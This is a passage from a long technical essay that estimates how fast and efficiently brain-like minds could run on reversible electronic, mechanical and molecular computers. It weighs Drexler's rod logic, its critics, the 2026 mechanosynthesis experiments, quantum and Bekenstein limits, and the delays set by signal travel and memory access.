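Nobody has yet built the momentum gate, but in simulations it was faster and made fewer errors than a gate that keeps each state near the bottom of its well, and it used no more energy. Both gates typically needed ten to a hundred times the minimum energy, and an early version of the slower gate averaged 54 kT.

### Many slow minds or one fast one

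Like capacitors, sliding mechanical parts such as Drexler's rods lose less energy when they run more slowly. Earley's thesis, *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021), proves that no system, classical or quantum, can improve on this kind of scaling. For a reversible machine of mass M that gives off heat at a rate P, the number of operations per second grows at best as √(PM), while for an irreversible machine it grows as P.

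A machine loses heat through its surface, so P grows as the volume to the power 2/3, while mass grows in proportion to volume. Earley (2020) concludes in *Engines of Parsimony* that a reversible machine's total speed grows as the volume to the power 5/6. If the volume grows a millionfold, the reversible machine does 100,000 times as many operations per second and the irreversible one only 10,000 times as many, but each part of the reversible machine runs at a tenth of its original speed.

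That suits any job that engineers can split among many processors. Vaire's chief executive, Rodolfo Rosini, told Kahn that the company's main insight was to apply reversible logic to chips that resemble graphics processors. The slow clock matters less on such chips because they do thousands of similar calculations at once.

A brain also does many things at once, but a thought is a chain of spikes, each of which has to wait for the ones before it, and more hardware can't shorten that chain. Suppose a machine needs a thousand steps in a row for each millisecond of brain time, which is what the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement allows for each spike. Suppose also that RC is one picosecond and that spare circuits undo each step while the next one goes ahead, which doubles the number of operations. The table compares this machine's power with that of an ordinary machine doing the same work, with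 the ordinary machine's power at a speed-up of 1,000 set to 1. It leaves out leakage and the power supply.

| Speed-up | Time for each step | Power, ordinary machine | Power, reversible machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 nanosecond | 1 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 100 picoseconds | 10 | 0.4 |
| 100,000 | 10 picoseconds | 100 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 picosecond | 1,000 | no saving |

At a speed-up of 1,000, the reversible machine uses 250 times less power, though achieving this saving would require a resonator with a Q of more than 1,000. The advantage disappears before the speed-up reaches a million. If ten sequential steps per millisecond were enough, the same savings would be available at speeds 100 times higher, and a millionfold speed-up would still use 25 times less power. Whether reversible hardware can help a very fast mind therefore also depends on how many sequential steps a thought needs.

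Reversible hardware can make a single mind faster when cooling limits its speed. But because its power use grows with the square of speed, the reversible machine in the table could use its 250-fold saving to run only 16 times faster than an ordinary machine on the same power. Running more minds at a lower speed would produce far more thinking. A hundred minds at a speed-up of 1,000 would use the same power as one mind at 10,000 and do ten times as much thinking in total, but they would need a hundred times as much hardware.

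The trade-off is worse for a brain because its parts constantly send each other signals, and Earley's square-root law covers operations but not communication. She analyses molecular computers that move forwards by random jostling with only a slight push. If b measures the push, a single step takes a time proportional to 1/b, but an interaction between two units takes a time proportional to 1/b². Halving the push therefore makes each step take twice as long and each interaction four times as long. She finds that the same result applies to other kinds of reversible computer.

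Neurons in the brain also fire less than once per second on average, so fewer than one synapse in a thousand receives a spike in any given millisecond. An adiabatic circuit that charged every node in every cycle would have to recover more than 99.9% of its energy to match an ordinary circuit that switches only when a spike arrives. Designers could avoid this by cutting off the ramped supply to idle synapses or by sharing one busy circuit among many synapses. Thornton expects adiabatic logic to suit repetitive tasks that keep the hardware occupied, which favours the shared circuit.

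### How much a brain-like machine must forget

Most of the erasure in a digital copy of a neuron comes from the arithmetic rather than from the neuron's own behavior. Neurons do lose a lot of information themselves, which makes them look like poor candidates for reversible computing. The voltage leaks away, a spike resets it, and a vast number of different input patterns end in the same spike.

A machine can reverse the addition of a synapse's contribution to a running total by subtracting the contribution again. It can always recompute the contribution from the synapse's strength, which it stores anyway, and a record of which neurons fired. An 8-bit multiplier discards about 140 bits at each synaptic event, or about 1.4 × 10^16 bits per second of brain time. These bits are therefore intermediate results, and the machine can immediately undo the steps that produced them instead of erasing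 them.

The remaining erasure comes from the decay of the neuron's own voltage. With a time constant of 10 milliseconds, the voltage loses about a tenth of its value every millisecond. On a digital scale, this maps every ten neighbouring values onto nine, which erases log2(10/9), or 0.15 bits. That is about 150 bits per second for each neuron and 1.3 × 10^13 for all 86 billion, a thousandth of what the multipliers discard. If each erasure takes Thornton's 3 million zeptojoules, the total is about 40 milliwatts at brain speed. At a speed-up of a million, it is 40 kilowatts, compared with 40 megawatts for the multipliers' erasures.

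The estimate assumes one voltage per neuron. A model that followed a thousand separate voltages along each neuron's branches would lose as much as the multipliers do. Random synapses could add to the loss. If the machine took its randomness from heat, it would have to store or erase a random bit for each spike that arrives at a synapse, on the order of 10^14 bits per second of brain time. A reversible program that generates random-looking numbers from a short seed would avoid this.

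In principle, the machine need not erase even the information that neurons themselves forget. The starting state of a mind cut off from the world determines all its later states, so the machine could keep that state and use Bennett's scheme to clear the rest reversibly. But 70 minutes of thought in steps of a millisecond would need room for 23 saved states and about 7,500 times as many steps, which would cancel most of the speed-up. A mind that sees and hears would also have to keep a complete record of its sensory input or erase it. Erasing it would take little energy, since the eyes send the brain roughly ten million bits a second.

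The best erasure rate therefore depends on how fast the machine runs. Suppose each step switches about as many nodes as a saved state has bits, and the machine has room for eight saved states. At the table's speed-up of 10,000, erasing a state uses the same energy as 50 reversible steps, and by Thumann and Soloveichik's calculation the machine should erase one state every 22 steps. At 100,000, an erasure uses the energy of only five reversible steps, and the best interval falls to seven steps. The extra erasures raise the power in that row from 40 to about 51. At a million, erasing uses less energy than undoing, so the machine should erase everything immediately, as an ordinary computer does.

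## Mechanical nanocomputers: how they would work and whether they can be built

Adiabatic circuits save energy by moving charge slowly and recovering it. Moving parts can do the same. Mechanical computers are older than electronic ones: Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose machine with brass gears in the 1830s, and in the following decade Thomas Fowler built a calculator out of wooden rods that slid between three positions. Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), the technical book that followed *Engines of Creation*, works out what a machine made of sliding rods could do if every rod were a single molecule of diamond-like carbon.

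### One gate, one cycle

Drexler's rod logic stores a bit as the position of a rod about a nanometre wide that slides lengthwise in a channel. Knobs stick out of the rod's side. Where two rods cross at right angles, a knob on one can block a knob on the other and stop that rod from moving. Such a crossing is called an interlock. Freitas (1999) puts its volume at about 16 cubic nanometres in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, a survey of what nanoscale medical machines might do.

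Suppose an output rod crosses two input rods. An input rod at rest stands for 0 and blocks the output rod. An input rod that has slid forward stands for 1 and leaves the way clear. One cycle then goes as follows:

1. A drive mechanism pulls on both input rods. Each one slides forward or stays put, depending on whether earlier rods block it.
2. The drive pulls on the output rod through a spring. If both inputs have moved, the output rod slides forward. Otherwise a knob stops it, and the spring stretches and stores the energy.
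3. Knobs on the output rod now block or free the rods of the next gates, which move in their turn.
4. The drive eases off in the opposite order, last rod first. Every stretched spring gives its energy back to the drive, and the rods return to rest.

The output rod moves only if both inputs are 1. If a moved output rod stands for 0, the gate is a NAND gate. The output rod must be reset before the input rods, because an input rod that went back too early would hit the knob of an output rod that was still forward. Resetting in this order also carries out Bennett's method in hardware.

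The machine uses registers to store the results it has to keep. In the simplified version that Freitas describes, a ball sits on one side of a barrier or the other. To clear the register, the machine lowers the barrier, lets the ball wander, and then pushes it to the 0 side with a spring-loaded rod. This releases kT ln 2 of heat, as with the single gas molecule in its box. To write a 1, the machine uses an input rod to push the ball back against the spring before raising the barrier, and it recovers this work when the spring rod retracts.

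A rod switches in about 0.1 nanoseconds. A block of logic needs three sets of rods to move one after another and then return, which takes about 0.6 nanoseconds, so a clock period of one nanosecond is reasonable.

### Checking the benchmark

Drexler's benchmark design fits a whole processor into a cube about 400 nanometres wide, roughly the wavelength of violet light. It has a million interlocks, 100,000 logic rods, 10,000 registers and a flywheel that stores energy between strokes. It runs about a billion instructions a second on 60 nanowatts, and each interlock gives off 0.013 zeptojoules per cycle. The table compares the figures Freitas reports with values calculated from the other numbers.

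| Quantity | Reported | Calculated from the other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Power per cubic metre | 10^12 W | 0.9 × 10^12 W |
| Instructions per second per picowatt | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Instructions per second per cubic metre | 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^28 |
| Mass | 10^-16 kg | 2.2 × 10^-16 kg if the cube were solid diamond |
| Total power | 60 nW | 42 nW for interlocks and register resets |

The figures agree to within a factor of about two, and the mass implies that the cube is a little less than half full. A million interlocks, each dissipating 0.013 zeptojoules a billion times a second, give off 13 nanowatts. If each of the 10,000 registers also erases one bit per cycle at the Landauer limit, the registers add 29 nanowatts. That leaves 18 of the 60 nanowatts in the last row for the drive, the flywheel and any registers that dissipate more than the limit.

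Most of the heat in this reversible design comes from its few erasures. Freitas gives the loss in each gate as about 0.003 kT per cycle, compared with 0.7 kT for a gate that erases a bit each time. But a machine that clears 10,000 registers for every million gate operations gives off about 0.01 kT per gate operation overall. He suggests that designs with fewer than one erasure per 10,000 gate operations may be possible.

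Even so, the benchmark is efficient, using about 60,000 zeptojoules per instruction. By Thornton's figure of a million times the Landauer limit, an ordinary chip uses 50 times as much energy for a single switching operation.

### A billion instructions a second

Suppose a brain copy running on such processors needs 1,000 instructions to move one model neuron forward by a millisecond. This is a modest allowance, because an average cortical neuron receives about five synaptic events in that time. A processor that runs a billion instructions a second would finish the step in a microsecond, so the model neuron would run 1,000 times faster than a biological one.

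Giving each of the brain's 86 billion neurons its own processor would take 5.5 cubic millimetres of hardware and 5.2 kilowatts. That is about a quarter of the energy a living brain uses for the same amount of thinking. The strengths of 100 trillion synapses, at eight bits each, would add less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre if they were stored at the density Freitas gives for register rods. (These figures leave out the messages between processors.)

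Adding processors would not make this mind faster if each instruction depends on the result of the one before. Even if extra processors could run 900 of the 1,000 instructions, the remaining 100 would limit the speed-up to a factor of 10,000. A speed-up of a million would require a neuron model with only one sequential instruction per simulated millisecond.

Drexler's million-fold machine of 1986 avoided this limit by using nanocomputers only for the slower work of adjusting synapses. But it needed one for every synapse, and 100 trillion copies of the 1992 benchmark would fill 6.4 cubic centimetres and use 6 megawatts. They would fit in his sapphire mug, adding 40% to its 15 megawatts, but not in the single cubic centimetre he hoped for. The same number of much simpler processors would fit in that space. Freitas estimates that one with 2,000 interlocks and 100 registers, comparable to the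 first microprocessors, would take up a cube 33 nanometres wide.

A faster clock would not make signals in a mechanical computer travel faster, because a push moves along a rod no faster than sound. Freitas puts the speed of sound in diamond at about 10,000 metres per second, compared with 100 million for an electronic signal. He puts the shortest mechanical switching time at about 50 picoseconds, while a small transistor takes about 1 picosecond. Sound crosses 10 centimetres of diamond in 10 microseconds, 1,000 times faster than a spike travels the same distance in an ordinary long nerve fibre. A brain-sized machine would therefore need electrical or optical wires for its long connections to run more than 1,000 times faster than a brain. The advantages of mechanical logic are its small size and low heat.

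### Friction, jitter and sticking

The 0.013 zeptojoules is a calculated value, and critics doubt it. Their main objection begins with the random motion of the rods. Each rod in the benchmark passes through about 20 crossings, so it would be some 50 nanometres long and weigh roughly 2 × 10^-22 kilograms. At room temperature, heat alone would move such a rod along its channel at a typical speed of 4.5 metres per second. To switch the gate, the rod has to slide one nanometre in 0.1 nanoseconds, an average of 10 metres per second. An unrestrained rod would therefore wander almost half that distance while the gate was switching.

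A rod is easy to hold still. A spring with a stiffness of 1.3 newtons per metre would create an energy barrier of 40 kT against the rod drifting half a stroke, and a carbon-carbon bond is about 300 times stiffer than that.

Moving the rod quickly without losing much energy is harder. Anything that takes energy from a moving part also shakes it at random, because both effects come from the same jostling atoms. Drexler's design keeps this jitter small by assuming very little friction. Critics reply that even a flawless block of diamond, flexed a billion times a second, would lose about as much energy to its own vibrations as Drexler assumes for the rods. Rods that slide past and hit one another should lose perhaps a thousand times more.

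The critics make a similar point about quantum noise. A drive that held a rod to within 0.07 nanometres and corrected it every 10 picoseconds would push the rod at random, because quantum mechanics does not allow such close control without disturbing the rod. They calculate that this disturbance is only a few times weaker than the thermal noise that goes with Drexler's friction. Real machines made of thousands of atoms are normally much noisier than the quantum minimum, so a design this close to it probably leaves something out.

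If the critics are right about the factor of a thousand, each interlock would give off about 3 kT per cycle, and the benchmark would use 13 microwatts instead of 60 nanowatts. The energy per operation would still be very small compared with present chips, but the power density would be 200 trillion watts per cubic metre. Friction losses per operation fall in proportion to speed, so power falls with the square of speed, and slowing the clock by a factor of about 30 would bring the gates back to their original power. The speed-up in the example above would then fall from 1,000 to about 30. Designers could also make the parts larger, which would reduce the effect of jitter but make them slower and use more power. Such a machine would probably work eventually, but it is doubtful that it would outperform transistors.

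The rods might also stick. Carbon atoms at a bare diamond surface have unused bonds, so two such surfaces would weld together on contact. Drexler's designs therefore cap the surfaces with hydrogen or other atoms that use up these bonds. A carbon-hydrogen bond takes over four electronvolts to break, about 160 kT at room temperature, so heat alone would almost never break one. A missing hydrogen or a stray reactive molecule is a greater danger. The benchmark's interlocks meet 10^15 times a second, so four months of operation would involve 10^22 contacts, any of which could jam a rod if it started a reaction.

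### Links and joints instead of rods

A later design, described in *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018), avoids sliding surfaces by making every part of the computer from stiff bars connected by pivots.

Their basic element, the lock, consists of two parallelograms of bars with a connecting bar between them. An upright parallelogram represents 0 and a leaning one represents 1. When one leans, the connecting bar tilts and is no longer parallel to the sides of the other. The other parallelogram then can't move, because its bars would have to swing along different arcs. At most one side can therefore be 1 at a time.

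The second element, the balance, is a bar with a pivot at each end and one in the middle, like a pair of scales. A clock pushes the middle. If a lock holds one end, the other end moves, so the data in the locks determines where the motion goes. Chains of locks and balances can form any logic gate as well as memory. If the clock runs backwards, the data moves backwards too, which makes the design suitable for reversible computing.

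Rotating joints have much less friction than sliding rods. Merkle and colleagues calculate that a molecular joint turning at 100 million cycles a second loses 2.4 × 10^-27 joules, and that a whole lock loses about ten times as much, which is still roughly 120,000 times less than the Landauer limit. Even one erasure for every 120,000 lock operations would double the machine's heat, so a computer would have to be almost perfectly reversible to get close to this figure. Frank (2018) reports a similar figure in *Back to the Future*: 3.9 × 10^-26 joules for a complete NAND gate, about 74,000 times less than the minimum for any irreversible computer.

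In exchange for this efficiency, the design is larger and slower. The molecular lock that Merkle and colleagues drew contains 120,695 atoms and measures 27 by 32 by 7 nanometres, nearly 400 times the volume of a rod-logic interlock. At 100 million cycles a second, a processor that finished one instruction per cycle would run the 1,000-instruction neuron only 100 times faster than a biological neuron.

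Seet, Ouldridge and Doye (2022), in *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits*, object that designs of this kind leave out the kinetic energy of the moving parts. The parts start and stop in every cycle, and the machine has to recover their energy each time. Merkle and colleagues assume that half of the lock's mass swings back and forth by 10 nanometres. At its top speed of 6.3 metres per second, that mass has a kinetic energy of about 18 zeptojoules, or 4.3 kT, which is over 700,000 times the energy lost to friction in the joints.

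Seet and colleagues report that tiny beams vibrating in a vacuum have quality factors of 1,000 to 10,000 at these frequencies, so the beams lose between 0.6% and 0.06% of their energy in each cycle. A lock with the same quality factors would lose 0.01 to 0.1 zeptojoules per cycle. That is at least 450 times the friction that Merkle and colleagues calculated, but still well below the Landauer limit for erasing a bit. At a billion cycles a second, the lock's energy of motion would be a hundred times greater. With a quality factor of 1,000, it would then lose 2.7 kT per cycle, which is more than the Landauer limit.

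### Gates that work with the heat

Seet and colleagues propose much smaller gates whose parts carry little more energy than heat gives them. Their NAND gate has two input bars tethered to a winged piece that can turn freely. The wings push the output bar to 0 only if both inputs are 1. A rotating external field drives the parts through each cycle. The field doesn't depend on the data, so in principle it can drive many gates at once.

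In their simulations, the heat per operation fell in proportion to the clock speed. At 1.44 billion cycles a second, a single gate made no errors in 120,000 trials at room temperature, and none at four times that absolute temperature. Errors appeared only at 1,788 kelvin. Directly connected gates had error rates of 4.6% for two in a row and 12.9% for three, because each extra link made the chain floppier. Staggering the gates, so that each one settled before the next started, solved most of the problem. With extra parts to strengthen the signals, a half-adder, which adds two bits to produce a sum and a carry, then made no errors in 4,800 trials of each transition at twice room temperature.

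The 120,000 trials without an error are too few to show the reliability a computer needs, but the runs at higher temperatures allow a rough extrapolation. The worst transition between inputs failed once in 2,000 trials at four times room temperature. If errors happen when heat carries a part over an energy barrier, that transition would fail about once in 1.6 × 10^13 trials at room temperature. A processor with a million such gates, running a billion cycles a second, would make about 60 errors every second, so it would need stiffer gates or some form of error correction.

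The simulation also leaves out the effects that worry critics of rod logic. Its parts repel one another at close range but never attract, so they can't stick. Each part is perfectly rigid, so it can't lose energy to internal vibrations, and the only drag comes from air. The results show that the logic can survive random motion, but they are weak evidence about friction between real molecules. Seet and colleagues simulated only a single bit of memory, and they expect such gates to remain impractical to make in the near future.

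### Smalley's fingers

Building a mechanical nanocomputer requires a way to put atoms where the design needs them. Drexler proposed doing this with molecular machines that hold reactive molecules and press them into place. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in Scientific American in 2001 that this could never work in general. He said that a chemical reaction involves all the atoms around the site, and that a machine that tried to control each of them would need more manipulators than there is room for. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which the atoms would bond to the manipulator and not come off.

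Drexler replied that his machines have no such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes already guide reactions by bringing whole molecules together in the right position, and he argued that a machine could do the same with a stronger grip. The argument continued in Chemical & Engineering News in 2003, where Smalley said that enzymes need water and that a machine working in water could not make materials such as silicon or steel. Drexler answered that he had instead proposed reactions in a vacuum, with mechanical positioning in place of a solvent. By the end, Smalley was mostly attacking a device that Drexler no longer proposed, and Drexler had calculations but no experiment demonstrating the reactions he needed.

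The US National Academies considered the question in 2006 as part of a review of federal nanotechnology research. Their committee accepted that such systems could be studied with theoretical calculations, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict their range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency. It recommended funding researchers who could link the models to experiments. The committee did not rule out molecular manufacturing, but it did not endorse any timetable for it.

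### Placing atoms with molecular tools

The experiments closest to Drexler's idea date from 2026. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally maps a flat surface by holding a sharp metal tip over it and measuring a tiny current. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, reverses this arrangement by standing molecules upright on a flat piece of silicon and lowering a second, flat-ended silicon chip onto them. Each molecule acts as both a probe that images the chip and a tool that can change it.

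The tool is a small cage of carbon atoms with three legs and a germanium atom at the top, which holds a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) describe using it at 4 kelvin in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip's hydrogen-coated surface to make a reactive site, then removed the iodine from a tool and lined the two up. With the voltage at zero, they brought the chip closer in steps of 50 picometres, about a third as long as an ordinary carbon-carbon bond. After each step they pulled back and took an image, until an image showed that the tool had lost its carbon pair.

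This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. Adding a second pair next to the first worked in 71 of 73. Placing pairs on top of existing ones, to make chains of four carbon atoms, worked in 92% of attempts for one chain and 84% for its neighbour. The largest pattern the team made was an X of nine pairs. One of the most common failures, in nine of 351 attempts, was the exposed carbon pulling a hydrogen atom off the surface near its target. Hydrogen caps therefore usually hold even against a very reactive tool, but a rod-logic machine would need them to hold far more reliably.

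Whether the tool leaves its carbon behind depends on how firmly the surface holds it. In the companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon. When the tool pulls back after touching the surface, the carbon pair is bonded to germanium in the tool and silicon in the surface. By their calculations, breaking the germanium bond takes 5.21 electronvolts and breaking the silicon bond takes 5.18. The bonds that hold the silicon atom in the surface are weaker, at 2.2 to 2.6 electronvolts each, so the tool can also tear the silicon atom out. In one series, the tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts.

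Blue and colleagues then replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which binds the pair with 5.49 electronvolts, and shortened the legs. The new tool never released its carbon. It pulled out a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 63 of them at 4 kelvin and 100 at 77 kelvin, and the team used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence. So a tool can hold on to the atoms it carries, as Smalley said, but chemists can control which bond breaks by choosing the atoms in the tool and preparing the surface. His objection is much stronger against a universal tool than against a set of specialised ones.

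The experiments also show that silicon atoms left without neighbours do not always stay where they are. When Blue and colleagues removed atoms from two adjacent rows, the atoms beside the gaps moved together and formed a new bond across the trough, even at 4 kelvin. Designers of atomically precise parts therefore have to choose structures that are stable at every stage of construction.

These patterns are still far from a computer. A benchmark processor weighing 10^-16 kilograms contains about five billion carbon atoms, and placing them in pairs, one pair a second, would take 79 years. If each placement succeeds 93% of the time, even a nine-pair X comes out perfect only about half the time. Building a flawless processor would require an uncorrected error rate below one in billions of placements. Building one processor for each of the brain's neurons within a year would take seven trillion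 tools, each placing one pair a second.

This is why Drexler wanted machines that could build more machines. According to the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, his plan later changed from swarms of cooperating microscopic assemblers to a factory the size of a microwave oven that would turn pure chemicals into finished products. Both versions need tools that reload themselves, but CBN moves to a fresh molecule after each transfer.

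### Larger mechanical gates

Engineers have made working mechanical logic at larger sizes. According to Freitas, a group at the University of Minnesota built NAND and NOR gates in 1990 with sliding elements about 30 micrometres long, 30,000 times the width of Drexler's rods. In 1996, other researchers made a reversible mechanical latch of about 50 nanometres and operated it with the tip of a microscope. That same year, James Gimzewski's group at IBM pushed single carbon-60 molecules along steps in a copper surface, like the beads of an abacus.

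None of these devices was a computer, and scaling down standard manufacturing methods further will not produce one small enough. Merkle and colleagues calculate that a common commercial micromachining process with details two micrometres wide could fit the equivalent of 2,200 transistors on a chip 2.8 centimetres square, about as many as an early pocket-calculator processor had. Such gates may be useful near strong radiation or at high temperatures, where electronics fail, but they can't be used to test the claims about friction between single molecules.

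### Two readings of forty years

Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) reports that Damian Allis, a computational chemist at CBN who had worked on the theory for 22 years, suggested the 2026 results may have ended the long controversy over feasibility. His claim is fair for the narrow question of whether a molecular tool can form a chosen bond at a chosen place by mechanical force. But both papers are preprints from one company, and their co-authors include Freitas and Merkle, who designed the link-based computer. The papers describe small patterns on cold silicon, with no moving parts and no diamond.

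The statistician Cosma Shalizi reached the opposite view over the same period. In *Nanotechnology* (1995, revised July 2026), a page of notes, he recalls that *Engines of Creation* convinced him around 1990 and that he had stopped believing it by 2004. Molecular technology has kept improving, he writes, but even people whom Drexler inspired have ended up with methods that are "much more wet, stochastic and dirty", and he does not think this is because they were too stupid or conservative to follow the original plan. He still admires the book as serious speculation and credits it with bringing real nanotechnology about sooner. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* similarly distinguishes Drexler's "radical" version from the gradual kind, which it found was making the biggest advances.

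Frank offers a partial defence of the slow progress. Reversible machines, including Drexler's, had to compete with transistors that kept improving, so investors would have had to bet against the next several generations of ordinary chips. Basic science agencies thought the work too practical, and industry thought it too radical. This explains the lack of funding for mechanical computers better than it explains the slow progress in chemistry. The first step in Drexler's plan, using a molecular tool to place a reactive fragment, did not have to compete with transistors, but it still took four decades.

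## Limits on speed from quantum mechanics, distance and memory access

Even a machine with no friction and no waste heat would need time to change state, send signals between its parts and fetch stored data. Quantum mechanics limits the rate of state changes, but that limit is far above the rate any brain-like machine would reach. Signal travel and memory access restrict speed far more.

### The fastest possible switch

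A machine changes a bit by moving between two physical states that a measurement can reliably tell apart. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this takes any quantum system at least

t = h/4E

where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have. At one electronvolt, t is 1.03 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a nanosecond).

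Their proof treats a quantum state as a sum of parts with different energies. Each part oscillates, and parts with more energy oscillate faster. The state becomes fully distinct from its starting point once the parts have drifted far enough out of step. This happens fastest for an equal sum of two parts, one at the lowest energy and one 2E above it, which are half a cycle apart after h/4E. A system that passes through a long sequence of distinct states, instead of alternating between two, needs h/2E for each. With one joule, it can therefore make at most about 3 × 10^33 changes a second.

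A brain-like machine needs very little energy to satisfy the quantum limit on speed. Sped up a million times, the brain's 10^14 synaptic events a second become 10^20. If each event takes 10,000 switchings, the machine makes 10^24 switchings a second, which requires a third of a billionth of a joule. That energy has to be present in the switches, but it need not turn into heat.

At ordinary speeds, thermal noise sets a much higher minimum energy than quantum mechanics does. Quantum mechanics requires at least 0.17 zeptojoules for a switch that works in a picosecond, about a twenty-fifth of kT at body temperature, but the switch needs about 40 kT to hold a bit reliably despite thermal noise. The two requirements become equal only at a switching time of about one femtosecond. Real transistors switch far more slowly than the quantum limit allows. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*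 (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) estimates that one operation in a recent transistor uses about 10^-16 joules, enough to allow switching in under two attoseconds. A picosecond is 600,000 times longer. The paper attributes the gap to gates that move millions of electrons, but its figure for the transistor's capacitance implies only about 600 electrons at one volt.

Chemical bonds probably also limit ordinary matter to about one change per femtosecond. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a review of the limits on very large computers, notes that above 10^15 changes a second the energy involved exceeds that of molecular bonds. If a thought needs a thousand sequential steps for each millisecond of brain time, femtosecond steps would still allow a billionfold speed-up.

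The theorem does not strictly limit computing, either. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed a quantum computer whose state is spread over many successive steps of a calculation. Each step barely changes the state, so the machine passes through only about three fully distinct states, however many gates the calculation has. In his basic design, the clock slows as the calculation gets longer, but the energy falls faster, so the number of gates per second per joule grows without limit. The design would not help build a fast mind, because its clock is slow, but it shows that energy alone cannot cap computing speed. Jordan argues that a real cap also needs limits on how densely information can be packed and how fast it can travel.

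### What one kilogram could compute

Hans Bremermann, whose papers on the subject include *Quantum noise and information* (1967), had earlier tied computing speed to mass. Einstein's E = mc² gives the energy in a mass m, and dividing by h turns it into a rate:

bits per second = mc²/h

Bremermann's limit for one kilogram is 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Bremermann's Limit* gives a figure about 50% higher and counts the power supply as part of the mass. Physicists heavily criticised Bremermann's derivation, partly for misreading the uncertainty principle. Bekenstein and Schiffer (1990), in *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, consider the limit partly vindicated because other arguments lead to the same kind of formula.

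Jacob Bekenstein's own bound concerns storage. He found that black holes would allow violations of the second law of thermodynamics unless the entropy of ordinary matter had a ceiling set by its mass and size. Since entropy counts possible states, the same ceiling applies to stored information:

bits = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

Here R is the radius of the region, E is its total energy including its mass, c is the speed of light, and ħ is h divided by 2π. Sandberg simplifies the bound to 2.6 × 10^43 bits times the mass in kilograms times the radius in metres. A 1.4-kilogram brain, treated as a sphere 6.8 centimetres in radius, could hold at most 2.5 × 10^42 bits. Storing the strengths of its 100 trillion synapses at eight bits each takes about 8 × 10^14 bits. Ordinary molecular matter holds far less than the bound allows, but Sandberg cites an estimate by Drexler of about ten atoms per bit, at which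 all of the brain's synaptic strengths would fit into a cube 54 micrometres wide.

Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, combined limits of both kinds in an imaginary computer weighing one kilogram and filling one litre. Using the Margolus-Levitin theorem, he calculated its top speed as

operations per second = 4mc²/h = 5.4 × 10^50

which is four times Bremermann's figure. It could store about 2 × 10^31 bits. To reach these figures, the machine would have to turn all of its mass into radiation at 590 million kelvin. Correcting its errors could take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun. Lloyd also considered a kilogram of cool, solid matter with one bit on each of its 10^25 atoms. Each bit could change about 10^15 times a second, for a total of 10^40 operations, which is 10^16 times what the million-fold brain copy above would need.

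Even in Lloyd's extreme machine, signals would be slow compared with computation. Each bit could change about ten billion times while light crossed the machine's ten-centimetre width, so the machine's parts would have to work almost independently, unlike those of a brain.

### How size limits speed

Light in a glass fibre travels at roughly 200 million metres per second, 20 million times faster than a spike in an ordinary long nerve fibre. A brain-sized machine with optical links could therefore run 20 million times faster than a brain before delays in its long connections limited its speed, or two million times faster if it also had to match the fastest nerve fibres.

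A larger machine has a lower top speed. If its signals may take no longer to cross it than a thought allows, then

top speed-up = (allowed time × signal speed) / width

Sandberg allows signals about a tenth of a second to cross the mind, because the human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds. With signals travelling at the speed of light, a human-like mind running at normal speed could be up to 30,000 kilometres wide. A copy that had to keep the timing of individual long fibres would allow only 10 milliseconds, the time a spike takes to cross the brain. The table gives the greatest width under each assumption. Using glass fibre would reduce every width by a third.

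| Speed-up | Width if signals must cross in 10 ms of the mind's time | Width if 100 ms is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 km | 30,000 km |
| 1,000 | 3 km | 30 km |
| 10,000 | 300 m | 3 km |
| 1,000,000 | 3 m | 30 m |
| 1,000,000,000 | 3 mm | 3 cm |

Under the stricter assumption, a mind running a million times faster than a human brain could run on a machine the size of a room, but not one the size of a data centre. At a billion times faster, the machine could not be as large as a brain, even under the looser assumption.

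Sandberg measures the same effect with a ratio, S, equal to a system's length divided by the distance a signal travels in one cycle. The brain has an S of about 1, given a length of 0.1 metres, signals that travel at 100 metres per second and a cycle of one millisecond. He estimated S at between 0.001 and 0.01 for the microprocessors of 1999, and expected the problem to grow. A chip two centimetres wide that runs at three billion cycles a second has an S of about 0.2 even if its signals move at the speed of light, so chips have lost most of their earlier advantage over the brain on this measure.

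At a fixed density, adding memory also lowers a machine's top speed. The number of synapses it can hold grows with the cube of its width, while its top speed is inversely proportional to its width. A machine with a thousand times as many synapses as a brain would be ten times wider than one with a brain's number, and at most a tenth as fast. Sandberg calculates that a ball of diamond would collapse under its own weight at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres. Light takes 65 milliseconds to cross a ball that size, so the largest possible diamond brain could just about think as one mind at human speed.

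He suggests that large minds could avoid part of the delay by working in layers, as people already do. In people, fast local systems handle most perception and movement, and slower systems that draw on the whole brain step in when needed. A very large mind could have more such levels, with quick thinking inside each small region and slow agreement between regions. But some parts of such a mind would speed up more than others, and its most widely shared thoughts would speed up least.

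### Waiting for memory

A processor may also have to wait for data from memory. Ege Erdil's forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives delays for Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that runs at 1.41 billion clock ticks a second. Reading from the L1 cache, the chip's nearest memory, takes about 30 ticks, or 21 nanoseconds. Reading from the larger L2 cache takes 200 to 350 ticks, or 140 to 250 nanoseconds.

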